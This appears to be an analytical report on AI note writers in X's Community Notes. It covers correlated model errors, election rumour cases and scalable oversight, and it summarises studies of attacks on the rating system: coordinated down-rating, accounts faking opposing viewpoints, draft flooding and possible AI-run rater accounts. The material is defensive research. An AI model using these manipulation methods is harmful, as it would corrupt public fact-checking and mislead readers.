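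The labels may depend as much on the feeds as on the models. The emphasis on manipulated media still matters, because Li and Bakker's AI writer had no tool for detecting AI-generated content. If other AI writers also lack such tools, they may share a weakness on a subject they often write about.

Indicator reports that AI accounts' choice of languages and topics reflects "the bias of their algorithmic setup". Li and Bakker studied a single AI writer and refer readers to Gong and Wu's *Characterizing AI Fact-Checkers and Their Contributions on Community Notes* (2026) for a description of all the AI writers. Uneven coverage is a reason to keep human writers involved and to build AI writers for neglected languages. It doesn't make raters' judgements less independent, because raters have nothing to judge when a post has no note.

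### Shared mistakes

There is good evidence that different language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In a second dataset of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models overlapped more in their errors, even when they came from different companies.

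Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people's mistakes would overlap too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) compared nine models from seven families with 100 human annotators. The task was to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the annotators' majority view as correct and found an average correlation of 0.39 between the models' errors. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

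A standard formula converts this correlation into an equivalent number of independent opinions. For k opinions whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Suppose ten AI writers assess the same claim. If their errors were independent, they would count as ten opinions, but at a correlation of 0.39 they count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Averaging cancels out individual writers' mistakes but not the ones they all share. Adding more writers of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number of opinions can't exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent opinions, depending on the dataset, which is about twice as many as for the models on these tasks.

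Using models from different companies may help less than expected. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models from five families on the same true and false statements, reading their verdicts both from their written answers and with simple classifiers trained on their internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false statements that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share was slightly higher across families than within them.

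The reason is that shared mistakes also depend on how often each model is wrong. If two models each accept a fraction p of false claims, they both accept

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each model errs on 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, both err on 4.5% of false claims, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 3.3%, while halving each model's error rate instead reduces it to 2.1%. In this example, better research would prevent more shared mistakes than switching to another company's model.

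### How far this applies to notes

These studies gave models fixed questions or statements and no web search, whereas an AI note writer can look up evidence and decline to write a note. Li and Bakker's writer rejected 29.0% of posts as unlikely to mislead anyone and 6.9% for lack of evidence. Search should make each writer more accurate, but it could also make the remaining errors more alike, because writers that find the same mistaken article will tend to repeat it. The figure of 2.2 opinions therefore illustrates the problem but is not an estimate for X.

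Most AI notes, however, come from X's own writer rather than from ten different systems. R Street noted in June 2026 that X had not published which models the AI accounts used, but X has since disclosed that its writer drafts with two Grok models. The MIT writer also relied on Grok for its research, so even a writer built outside X can reproduce Grok's mistakes. Nathan Young's early program, built on Perplexity and Claude, is a better example of an alternative to Grok-based writers.

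Grok also does some of the checking, since X's Helpfulness Rejector is a Grok model. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates weaker models because it accepts the errors it shares with them. The inflation was often larger for models from the same company. The Rejector predicts ratings and doesn't directly assess truth, but it might still predict good ratings for a note that contains an error it shares.

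Models can also disagree often. Particle.news' *Study Finds Top AI Models Disagree on Two‑Thirds of Real‑World Fact Checks* reports a test in which five models' verdicts differed on 672 of 1,000 claims. But a commenter in the forum discussion *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks* objected that some splits were only between "true" and "mostly true". Models that often disagree can still share errors. Kohli's nine models disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items but still counted as only about two independent opinions.

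The strongest reason to worry less about AI writers making the same mistakes is that on X they only propose notes, and people choose among them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. If raters could recognise the right answer, varied drafts would be valuable even when most of them shared a mistake. But raters would need to see drafts from different systems, which is less likely when one company's writer dominates and its filters choose what to submit.

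### Whether raters are becoming more alike

Human raters can reject a mistake that every model makes. CJR reported that they never gave Helpful status to the false draft about the Boston protest. But this protection works only if raters check facts as well as tone, and they had accepted many of the badly sourced health notes that Wu and colleagues examined.

Raters' reasons suggest that AI's advantage lies more in presentation than in accuracy. When raters criticised a note in Li and Bakker's trial, they tagged it as incorrect about as often for AI notes (24.0%) as for human notes (22.6%), and the difference could be due to chance. In R Street's figures, 31.9% of "not helpful" ratings on AI notes tagged the note as incorrect, compared with 31.6% on human notes. AI notes received somewhat fewer complaints overall, so raters may have seen slightly fewer errors in them. However, the tags wouldn't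 reveal a mistake that no rater noticed.

Some contributors already rely on Grok. In the trial, 2.6% of human notes linked to Grok's pages on X, compared with 0.4% of AI notes. That count misses contributors who consult Grok without citing it, and the data don't show how many raters use it to check notes. If many do, even agreement between left-leaning and right-leaning raters could be based on one model's answer.

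None of these studies measured whether raters' own judgements have become more alike since AI writers arrived. Li and Bakker leave open how AI affects the diversity of fact-checking. Researchers could start by using X's public ratings of human-written notes to compare how closely raters agreed before and after AI became common, once the model has accounted for raters' viewpoints and leniency. Closer agreement might only mean that the notes had improved, since raters also agree more on better notes. In a sharper test, specialists would identify false notes from both periods, and researchers would check whether raters had become more likely to approve the same ones. To find out whether chatbots were responsible, X could ask a random sample of raters how they had checked each note.

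## Simulated attacks and replays of other publication rules

Raters who share a mistake make the bridging score less reliable, and people can also undermine it deliberately. They can rate down a good note to suppress it, rate up a bad note to promote it, or submit so many drafts that few notes get enough ratings for a verdict.

Language models make flooding much easier because they can write plausible drafts at almost no cost. X's quotas limit AI writers that use its interface, but some automated accounts write notes without it. A flood can do harm even if nobody intends it. If 10,000 weak drafts attract five ratings each, they use up 50,000 ratings, enough for 5,000 other notes, which typically need ten each. Indicator reports that the drop in participation after Grok's launch included ratings, so fewer may be available.

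Models also help attackers promote false notes, because honest raters may approve a persuasive one without any fake accounts. They help least with suppressing notes, which requires little more than accounts that can rate them. Researchers have simulated attacks that use ratings, but apparently not attacks that submit large numbers of drafts.

### How many bad raters it takes

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. No one can tell from X's data which notes deserved to be shown, so the researchers simulated notes and raters and set their true values: helpfulness and political leaning for each note, leniency and political leaning for each rater. Honest raters judged notes based on these values, with some randomness. Each run had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, and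 the mix of ratings matched X's.

When 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. With realistic gaps in the ratings, it left 30% to 40% of them unpublished, even though all raters were honest and not sharply divided by politics. Sparse ratings therefore probably keep many helpful notes from being published even without an attack.

Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who judged unhelpful notes honestly but rated helpful ones down. When bad raters made up about 20% of all raters and targeted only notes with one political leaning, they suppressed virtually all the helpful notes with that leaning. Notes with the opposite leaning were unaffected. To suppress 90% of the targeted notes, bad raters had to make up between 5% and 19% of all raters, depending on how polarised raters were and whose notes they preferred to rate.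 Bad raters who did not coordinate, and rated down every helpful note, caused a general collapse when they made up about 12% of all raters.

Truong and colleagues attribute the collapse to the filter that drops raters whose ratings contradict notes' outcomes. Once there are enough bad raters, they change the outcomes, so their ratings look accurate. But the error rates were much the same with the filter switched off, so the filter seems to have given little protection even against smaller groups.

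A "small minority" of 5% to 20% would be a large group on X, where 5% of a month's writers and raters is about 30,000 people. But the simulation spread bad raters evenly over all notes, while a real group can concentrate on a few. On a note with 50 ratings, five people supply 10%. The simulated percentages are therefore more relevant to lasting control over one side's notes than to an attack on a handful of posts.

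The simulation also gave attackers an advantage, because they knew each note's true helpfulness. It tested only down-rating, so it provides no evidence about attempts to promote notes. Under the heaviest attacks, the share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from about 20% to about 1%. Almost all of those still published were unhelpful, because the attacks had suppressed the helpful ones.

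### Five accounts in a British election

A much smaller group may have succeeded in practice. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election to remove notes from posts by Conservative accounts, including then prime minister Rishi Sunak's. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election. The group rated down 97% of the corrective notes on 84 posts. It also wrote notes arguing that the posts needed no correction, sometimes in identical words. An unusually high share of the corrective notes lost their Helpful status.

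According to Indicator, this may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes, but it's unclear who was behind it. There is no sign that AI was involved. The tactics did not require it, and a group using a language model could easily have varied the repeated text. The election also took place more than a year before X allowed AI writers.

It is harder to establish that the group caused the notes to disappear, because notes on a prime minister's posts during an election also attract plenty of honest opposition. Indicator acknowledges that some of the group's arguments were correct and that some of its attempts failed.

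An analysis in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* has the same problem. Notes that had disappeared got substantially higher scores when the researchers left out raters they classed as dissimilar in viewpoint. We cannot tell from the ratings alone whether those raters were coordinating or had noticed real faults that sympathetic raters missed.

### Accounts that feign agreement

Promoting a note should be harder than suppressing one, because bridging requires support from both sides. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) examined whether one group could pose as both sides. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at X, and X added a defence before the paper was published.

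Because rater factors depend only on past ratings, an account that rates like a left-leaning user counts as left-leaning, whoever controls it. If a group's accounts build opposing rating histories and then endorse the same note, the algorithm treats this as agreement between opponents. In a simulation on X's public data, 100 invented accounts rated 100 notes each and received rater factors spread between −0.4 and 0.4.

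Selvam and colleagues then estimated how many extra ratings would lift recent notes above the 0.40 threshold. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten, first for the range of factors the simulated accounts had reached and then for a wider range found among real raters.

| Notes with a bridging score below | Factors from −0.4 to 0.4 | Factors from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (low enough for Not Helpful status) | 0% | 0% |
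| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% uses the wider range. The figure is 7.0% for the range that the simulation showed to be achievable. Notes with the lowest scores were safe from attacks of this size. The most exposed notes were those just below the threshold, but many of these are good notes that lack ratings, so an attack that pushes one over the threshold does not always publish a bad note.

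The analysis also showed that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score when the note's supporters are close together on one side and someone further out on the same side rejects it. Shared viewpoint then explains less of the supporters' approval, so the algorithm attributes more of it to the note itself. The effect can be tiny. If ten supporters have a factor of −0.5 and each of their ratings comes to 0.8 after the usual adjustments, a rejection from someone at −1 raises the score only from 0.254 to 0.265.

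Selvam and colleagues estimate that ten coordinated ratings would cost about $30.50, of which $30 is for the phone numbers that X requires, so automating the ratings would save at most 50 cents. But the estimate leaves out the labour of building rating histories. At their rate of five cents per rating, 100 ratings from each of ten accounts would cost another $50, and AI could remove much of that cost. Attackers would still need the phone numbers, and their accounts would still have to be at least six months old before they could rate.

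X's new defence is to ask some contributors to rate a note, then recalculate the note's score from their ratings alone. X withholds Helpful status if the result differs too much from the ordinary score. Attackers cannot choose which notes X asks them to rate. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts, but that figure comes from the cost model, not from a test of the defence.

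Other safeguards make it harder to reuse accounts. X looks for groups that repeatedly rate the same notes, and it checks whether a note's score holds up without the most active 0.1% of raters. It also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, but accounts that fake their viewpoints can satisfy that rule. Selvam and colleagues also considered stricter identity checks and a higher threshold, which would exclude honest contributors or delay good notes. Their simulations cover only Core and use data from January 2025, so they do not measure how vulnerable the whole system is now.

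There is little public evidence that anyone has promoted bad notes in this way. *Hijacking Community Notes*, a report by ActiveFence, which sells security services, examined 2,018 posts promoting content from Pravda, a Russian propaganda network. It reports that some of the notes on those posts supported the propaganda. Sincere believers could have written those notes, so they are weak evidence of coordination. Elon Musk has claimed that governments and traditional media could game the system, but Gizmodo points out that he offered no evidence.

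### Giving better raters more influence

Goyal and colleagues weight raters by adding one number for each, ρ_u, to Core's model:

r̂ = μ + i_u + ρ_u × i_n + f_u·f_n

ρ_u is higher for raters whose judgements follow note quality more closely. If it is 1 for everyone, the model is the same as Core's. When Goyal and colleagues fitted the model to X's data, the median rater's ρ_u was close to 1. Raters at the first percentile had 0.48 times their usual influence, and those at the 99th had 1.45 times.

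On notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, the new model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match Core's accuracy. This test measured accuracy as closeness to the same model's later estimate, so a model whose estimates quickly converged on a wrong value would also score well. Goyal and colleagues therefore also tested the models on artificial data, where the quality of each note was known. The new model was again more accurate, and its advantage grew with the share of bad raters.

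They also simulated suppression by groups of established raters, who gave "not helpful" ratings to well-rated notes from the other side. The squared distance that the attacked notes' scores moved was 8.2% smaller than under Core when each group had ten raters, and 38.8% smaller when it had forty. In ordinary distance, the reductions were roughly 4% and 22%. The benefit was smallest for the smallest groups, which is a drawback because the British operation used only five accounts. The test did not measure how many notes would have stopped being shown.

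Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that someone could earn a good reputation and then abuse it on a few targets. The accounts in Selvam and colleagues' simulation would probably keep normal influence, because they rate most notes much as honest raters would. The new term is better suited to limiting careless or openly partisan raters, who don't try to protect their reputation. Goyal and colleagues suggest exploring ways to give recent behaviour more weight, which might reduce an account's influence sooner after it starts to misbehave.

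### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte keeps X's scoring model and adds a second route to publication. The proposed rule compares a new note's ratings with those of notes X has already published. It uses four measures for each side of the political axis: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people far from the centre.

A new note qualifies if it does at least as well on all eight measures as each of five published notes. Higher is better on every measure except opposition. The rule blocks the note if any rejected note did at least as well on all eight. The note also needs a minimum of about eight typical ratings' worth of support, and it must still qualify after one imaginary, maximally hostile rating is added. The comparison doesn't depend on the notes' subjects, so a note about vaccines could qualify because X had published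 less well-supported notes about football and tariffs.

To test the rule, Laprevotte replayed the ratings of 857,256 notes written between 10 November 2025 and 30 August 2026 in the order they arrived, using earlier notes as precedents. X had published 91,670 of the test notes. The rule would have published 105,019, including 75.4% of those X published and 35,945 that X did not. Publishing every note selected by either X or the rule would have increased the number of published notes by 39%.

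When both X and the rule published a note, the rule was a median of 0.9 hours earlier, a figure that allows 65 minutes for X's processing and holding time. This gain is modest, since notes often arrive many hours after the post. The average lead was much larger, at 9.3 hours, because X took a very long time to publish some notes. The rule would therefore help mainly by publishing more notes and reducing the longest delays.

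Laprevotte judged quality by the ratings of randomly chosen users, which the rule itself did not use. Of these users' "helpful" and "not helpful" ratings, 85.8% were "helpful" for the added notes, about the same as for notes that only X published (86.5%) but lower than for X's published notes overall (90.8%). Nobody checked whether the added notes were accurate.

Of the additional notes that the rule admitted before their status locked, 34.1% no longer qualified at the end, after more ratings had arrived. X could recheck notes and remove those that no longer qualified, but readers would already have seen them.

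The quality figures cover only notes with at least three ratings from randomly chosen people, and such ratings can be scarce. In a comparison with a looser version of X's Gaussian scorer, only 5.5% of the notes that the precedent rule added and the looser scorer did not had at least three. A similar shortage could limit X's new defence against feigned agreement, which also depends on ratings that X has requested.

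### Easier to promote, harder to suppress

Laprevotte also simulated attacks on 10,000 published notes and 10,000 pending ones. The table shows the share of targets that different numbers of established accounts could suppress or promote, first under Core alone and then with the precedent rule as a second route.

| Coordinated accounts | Suppressed, Core alone | Suppressed, with the rule | Promoted, Core alone | Promoted, with the rule |
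|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4% | 5.6% | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 52.5% | 4.0% | 17.7% |
| 10 | 82.9% | 78.7% | 18.3% | 48.0% |
| 20 | 92.6% | 91.8% | 66.5% | 69.3% |

Adding a second route to publication makes notes harder to suppress, because an attacker has to block both routes, but easier to promote, because either route is enough. The share of targets that a single account can suppress falls from 24.4% to 5.6%, while the share that five accounts can promote rises from 4.0% to 17.7%. With twenty accounts, the second route makes little difference to suppression or promotion.

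The rule is the wrong choice if avoiding bad notes matters more than showing every good one, as it did to the original algorithm's designers. But the simulated attackers promoted pending notes of every quality, including some that deserved to be shown. A better test of the danger would have them promote only notes that specialists had judged false.

As a partial remedy, Laprevotte proposes requiring that a note still qualify without one of its supporting ratings. Under this rule, five accounts' success rate at promoting a note falls to 11.9%. The number of added notes also falls to 19,927, and the median lead shrinks to about ten minutes, which removes most of the gain in speed.

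In the simulation of Core alone, five accounts suppressed two-thirds of the published notes, which makes it more plausible that five accounts could have affected notes in the British election. Notes are somewhat harder to suppress in the real system. According to Selvam and colleagues, a published note's score must in some cases fall below 0.39 before the note loses its status, and other people's ratings may keep it above that.

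### How raters and attackers would respond

The attack simulations by Selvam and colleagues and by Laprevotte include no further ratings after the attackers have rated a note. On X, a newly displayed note attracts more raters, who may reject it if it is bad. A note promoted by attackers may therefore stay on display for less time than the simulations suggest, but even a few hours can matter. Display could also help a bad note if some raters defer to the status they see.

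Laprevotte's replay has a similar limitation. If X had displayed the 35,945 extra notes, more people would have rated them, and some contributors might not have written their own. The recorded ratings cannot reflect those reactions. X could measure them by using the second route on a random half of posts and comparing what happened to the notes on each half. Specialists could then check a sample of notes from each half for accuracy.

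Real attackers also adapt. In Goyal and colleagues' tests, partisan and random raters did not change their behaviour after their influence fell, and in Truong and colleagues' simulation, bad raters never tried promotion. Someone who has read X's public code could change tactics in response to a new defence. X can also suspend accounts or add safeguards, so a success rate measured against one version of the system may not last. Publishing the code and data helps defenders too. It allowed Selvam and colleagues to find a weakness, which X addressed before the researchers described it publicly.

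### AI-run rater accounts

There seem to be no documented cases of AI systems running rater accounts on Community Notes. The known automated accounts, such as the one that Indicator traced to Web3 Antivirus, write notes. Simulated juries help select drafts, but their predictions do not count as ratings in the bridging score.

Selvam and colleagues point out that no Community Notes product offers a public interface for submitting ratings. This makes automated rating harder but still possible, because AI agents can operate ordinary websites and apps. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because a rating is just a button press and perhaps a few tags, which reveal much less about who or what produced them than a written note does. In X's public data, an undeclared AI rater would look like any other pseudonymous contributor. X could find such accounts more easily because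 it can combine the ratings with private information about logins and devices.

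## Election rumours on which raters did not agree

Raters who sincerely disagree can keep an accurate note off a post, just as an attack on Community Notes can. Disagreement had this effect in June 2026 with a rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral election, even though the facts were public and 51 notes reported them correctly.

### The Los Angeles count

Los Angeles held its mayoral primary on 2 June. The following night, the Associated Press, whose automated feed supplies election results to news sites, added a new batch of votes in two updates. The first added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates, including the incumbent, Karen Bass, and a challenger, Nithya Raman. The second, sixty seconds later, added the votes for another group, which included Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative. Pratt received 21,870 votes in the batch, more than Bass (12,850) or Raman (9,521). But someone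 took a screenshot between the two updates, when the first group had gained 24,000 votes and Pratt none.

Pratt was slipping from second place to third in the overall count, so many people took the screenshot as proof of fraud. One post calling the result impossible drew 4.6 million views. Representative Anna Paulina Luna repeated the claim, Elon Musk boosted accounts that made it, and it reached President Trump. Some people spreading it were influencers whom prediction markets paid to post about the election. One of those markets, Kalshi, later asked its influencers to delete posts that cast doubt on the result.

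The claim was easy to check. The county published its results, independent trackers' figures matched them, and the Associated Press explained what had happened in its feed. The governor's press office called the claim a lie. Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, reviewed the county's records and concluded that every candidate had received votes in every update.

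*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) examined the public data as of 10 June. Contributors had proposed 60 notes on 29 posts with about 25 million views in total. The 51 accurate notes cited sources such as the county's results page and the feed of Decision Desk HQ, another organisation that reports election results. People wrote most of them, and AI writers wrote 13. None of the 60 notes reached Helpful status.

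One of X's AI drafts made the rumour look true. For a post with 2.9 million views, the collaborative-note system wrote that results showed "a batch where Spencer Pratt received no additional votes while others did", and cited NBC News and Wikipedia. News sites had briefly displayed those numbers, and the model confirmed that the screenshot was genuine but did not check whether Pratt had actually received no additional votes. A filter that compares screenshots with the cited pages, like the one in X's Community Writer, could easily have passed this draft. Later versions of the note were accurate.

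Grok had similar trouble. At first it called the count anomalous, while noting that the data might be incomplete. It disputed the rumour only after corrections had appeared online. In the meantime, some contributors wrote notes that cited Grok as proof of the rumour.

### How much the case proves

DiResta reports that the NoteTracker dashboard classified nearly all of these notes as deadlocked among raters, rather than as having too few ratings. Bad luck is also a poor explanation for their failure. If each of the 51 accurate notes had an independent one-in-ten chance of being shown, the probability that none would be shown is only about 0.5%.

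If each note had a one in ten chance of succeeding, 13 independent notes would all fail about a quarter of the time. These notes were not independent, because they concerned one claim and many of the same people may have rated several of them. They amount to a single case, which is weak evidence on whether AI notes do better or worse than human ones on election rumours.

DiResta attributes the deadlock to party loyalty. This is the most likely explanation, but the article does not test it directly or break down the ratings by rater factor. Anyone could produce that breakdown from X's public data, and it would show whether right-leaning raters rejected the notes while left-leaning raters approved them.

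DiResta also argues that evidence cannot settle a dispute if even Trump's own prosecutor fails to convince raters. The data don't fully support this, because the sources DiResta lists for the notes are election results and charts of them, and do not include Essayli's statement. Raters who distrusted the county might have responded differently to a note that quoted a prosecutor from their own side.

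Cases like this cannot show how often accurate election notes fail. DiResta wrote about Los Angeles because the failure was striking, and a rumour that raters quickly corrected would have attracted much less attention.

### An AI writer for the midterms

After the Los Angeles election, DiResta built an AI note writer for the November 2026 midterms. It monitors requests for notes on posts about US elections. Several models then sort the requests, look for evidence, draft corrections and check one another's work. DiResta approves each note before it goes to raters, because the program still makes mistakes.

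Claims about voting rules are easier to check than rumours about something that has just happened. If a post gives the wrong closing time for polling places or the wrong deadline for returning ballots, an official website usually lists the correct one. Stories of dead voters, destroyed ballots and corrupt poll workers recur in each election, but the place and the details are new. Before it can write anything useful, the program has to work out what a video supposedly shows, where and when someone filmed it, and what really happened.

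Many official sites block automated access, so the AI writer often can't use an official's explanation until a reporter or fact-checker repeats it. Sometimes there is no explanation yet, because the people who know what happened are busy running the election that day. The AI writer can't investigate a polling place itself.

In 2020, CISA, the federal agency that works with state election officials on security, ran a website called Rumor Control that answered viral claims quickly and clearly. An AI writing election notes would probably benefit more from a similar site that allows automated access than from a better language model.

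Evidence against a rumour can arrive late, as it did for James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. Talarico made no public appearances for nine days in early October 2026, and his campaign said he had flu. Republican officials and conservative users spread rumours of a mental health crisis (Goldin and Bedayn, 2026, *Posts falsely claim Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico was at a mental facility*). On Sunday 11 October, Musk repeatedly promoted a story that Talarico was at the Lindner Center of Hope in Ohio (Heer, 2026, *Elon Musk's James Talarico Smear Blew Up In His Face*). One post making the claim had been viewed millions of times by that day, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *Republicans Promoted a False Rumor About Talarico* (2026). The center announced that night that it had never treated Talarico.

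Until the center's statement gave note writers an independent source, an AI writer had little to cite except the campaign's own explanation. That explanation was true, but a campaign would also have a motive to hide a hospital stay. Nathan Young's early program, which filtered out negative claims, would have rejected a note that simply denied the rumour. Millions of people may already have seen the story by the time the center issued its statement, and better drafting or rating could not have shown them a well-sourced note in time.

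DiResta's program did submit a note on the rumour. DiResta uses this case and the Los Angeles one to illustrate the problem of getting people to agree on facts, and concludes that raters may not accept a correction even when its wording is accurate and neutral.

### NewsGuard's count

NewsGuard, an American company that rates the credibility of news sites, reported on 21 October 2026 that Community Notes had failed to flag "93.1% of false claims" about the midterms. According to *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP carried in The Straits Times, NewsGuard searched X for posts that advanced false election claims, and 13 of the posts it found had notes. Musk's account had promoted at least four of the false claims, and none of those posts had a note. X did not respond to AFP's request for comment.

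The 93% figure seems to describe posts rather than claims, because IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that posts spreading 23 of 27 false claims, or only 85%, went unflagged. If the 13 posts with notes were the remaining 6.9%, NewsGuard would have examined 188 or 189 posts. This total is inferred because AFP gave no sample size, dates or method, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026).

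NewsGuard started from claims it had already judged false and prominent enough to track, so its figure does not describe election posts in general. Counting posts also gives more weight to claims that many accounts copied. The main gap in the published figures is that they cover only displayed notes. A post without a displayed note might have had no proposed note, an accurate note that nobody rated, or dozens of accurate notes on which raters disagreed.

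The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and misinformation, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 election. According to Fortune (2024), 209 of the posts (74%) had accurate notes that were not shown. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) instead describes the 74% as a share of accurate notes, which is a different quantity if some posts had several. Either way, people were writing accurate notes long before X allowed AI writers, and most of those notes were not shown.

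The Center's 74% in 2024 and NewsGuard's 93.1% in 2026 do not establish a decline, because the first figure concerns posts or notes for which someone had already written an accurate correction, while the second apparently covers posts whether or not anyone had proposed a note. The two groups also chose their posts separately.

### Which subjects get notes

DiResta thinks Community Notes works very well on scams, AI-generated images and miracle cures, because no political party has a stake in defending them. In the field trial on X, AI notes likewise had a larger advantage on health than on politics. According to EconoTimes, Chuai and colleagues found that displayed notes also had less effect on the spread of political posts and of posts by high-profile accounts.

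Counting displayed notes would overstate how many false claims a programme corrects, because some notes do not correct a claim. In a sample of posts from election day in 2024, Indicator found Helpful notes on only 29% of the posts that a fact-checker could have checked, and a third of the Helpful notes were on posts that made no checkable claim. The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American vote since Meta dropped professional fact-checkers in the country. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that users did put notes on politicians' posts, but that some of the notes did something other than check facts.

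Meta has been testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America since September 2026, as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there too. Its Oversight Board had advised in March that notes were not an adequate replacement for fact-checking. Each new country needs enough raters on both sides of whatever divides it, which may have little to do with the American left and right. So a system can have many contributors in a country and still show few notes on its most important disputes.

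### Why a post has no note

Three problems can leave a false post without a visible correction. X's public data can often distinguish them if someone first judges which notes are accurate.

| Problem | What the data would show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No good draft | No accurate note with solid evidence | The Talarico rumour before the center's denial |
| Too few ratings | An accurate note with fewer than about ten ratings | The many notes that hardly anyone rates |
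| Disagreement | An accurate note with plenty of ratings, split by viewpoint | Probably the Los Angeles rumour |

A post can have more than one of these problems. It may have no good draft on the first day, then get one on the second day that raters do not agree on.

AI writers help most when nobody has written a note and the evidence is already online. In Los Angeles, people wrote plenty of accurate notes, so the 13 AI notes did not fill a gap.

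More drafts can worsen the shortage of ratings, because the same volunteers have to rate them all. Fortune (2025) describes a study that found thousands of notes with apparently no ratings. One bot-like account that flagged cryptocurrency scams had submitted more than 43,000 notes, of which only 3.1% appeared.

R Street's *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X's Community Notes Platform* suggests sending scarce ratings first to the writers with the best records. This would save effort overall, but like X's quotas, it would penalise a writer such as DiResta's for working on a subject where raters can't agree.

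There is no good evidence yet that AI drafting resolves disagreement. The AI writer in the field trial won over moderate opponents somewhat more easily than human writers did, but apparently not strong partisans. Shortly before the midterms, the journalist Will Oremus wrote that Community Notes still failed to address most election falsehoods despite its new AI writers (quoted in Political Wire, *The Election Lies Are Already Starting On X*, 2026).

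### Protecting legitimacy or allowing a veto

One view is that X is right to show nothing when raters disagree. People who distrust fact-checkers may accept a note because they know people like them approved it, and X would lose that advantage if it published notes that one side rejected. In *The Making of Community Notes*, Keith Coleman of X recalls that early mock-ups did well with people across the political spectrum, partly because the notes came from the community. This is evidence about how people react to notes they can see, and the experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues casts doubt on Coleman's explanation.

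A better argument for showing no note is that the rule also blocks false ones. In Los Angeles it kept X from displaying eight notes that endorsed the rumour, as well as the AI draft that seemed to confirm it. Under a looser rule, X might have displayed some of these along with the accurate notes.

DiResta takes the opposite view, that a party can block a correction by refusing to believe it. Before Community Notes, Twitter would probably have checked the claim against the official count and labelled the posts. Many people would have dismissed the label as biased, but they would have seen it. Under the current system, when raters do not agree on a note, readers cannot tell a post that dozens of contributors have corrected from one that nobody has checked.

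A veto of this kind needs a lot of people, at least in X's main scorer. Suppose a note has 100 ratings, half from raters with a factor of −0.8 and half from raters with a factor of 0.8, and each rater has a baseline of 0.2. A "helpful" rating then leaves 0.8 after subtracting the baseline, and a "not helpful" rating leaves −0.2. If everyone on one side finds the note helpful and a share p of the other side agrees, the formula gives

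i_n = (30 + 50p) / 108.97

The note reaches the 0.40 threshold when about 27% of the second side approves it, so nearly three-quarters of that side must reject it to keep it hidden. If a tenth of the first side also rejects it, the note needs approval from 37% of the second. A few committed partisans could block only a note that was already close to the threshold. The outcome in Los Angeles therefore probably reflects broad disbelief among the people who rated the notes.

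The people who rated these notes may not represent all contributors, because people mostly rate notes on posts they come across, and a fraud rumour spreads largely among those inclined to believe it. X could find out by asking randomly chosen contributors from both sides to rate notes on the next such rumour. It could also have an AI writer draft two versions of a note that state the same facts, and show each rater one of them at random. One version would cite the county, and the other an official whom sceptical raters are more likely to trust. If the second version won much more support, better drafting could resolve some of these disagreements. If both failed among randomly chosen raters too, X would have to decide whether notes reporting official vote counts should need raters' agreement at all.

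## Lessons for supervising AI on contested claims

Developers usually train language models on people's judgements of their answers, which works only when people can tell good answers from bad ones. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI when people can't. Some researchers propose dividing a task into parts small enough for a person to judge. Others favour debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides which is right.

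Researchers mostly test methods for supervising AI on questions with known answers, so that they can tell when the judge was fooled. Community Notes is a real-world case where the answers aren't known. Its volunteers cannot keep up with the drafts, and it has to rely on agreement between raters with opposing views instead of known answers.

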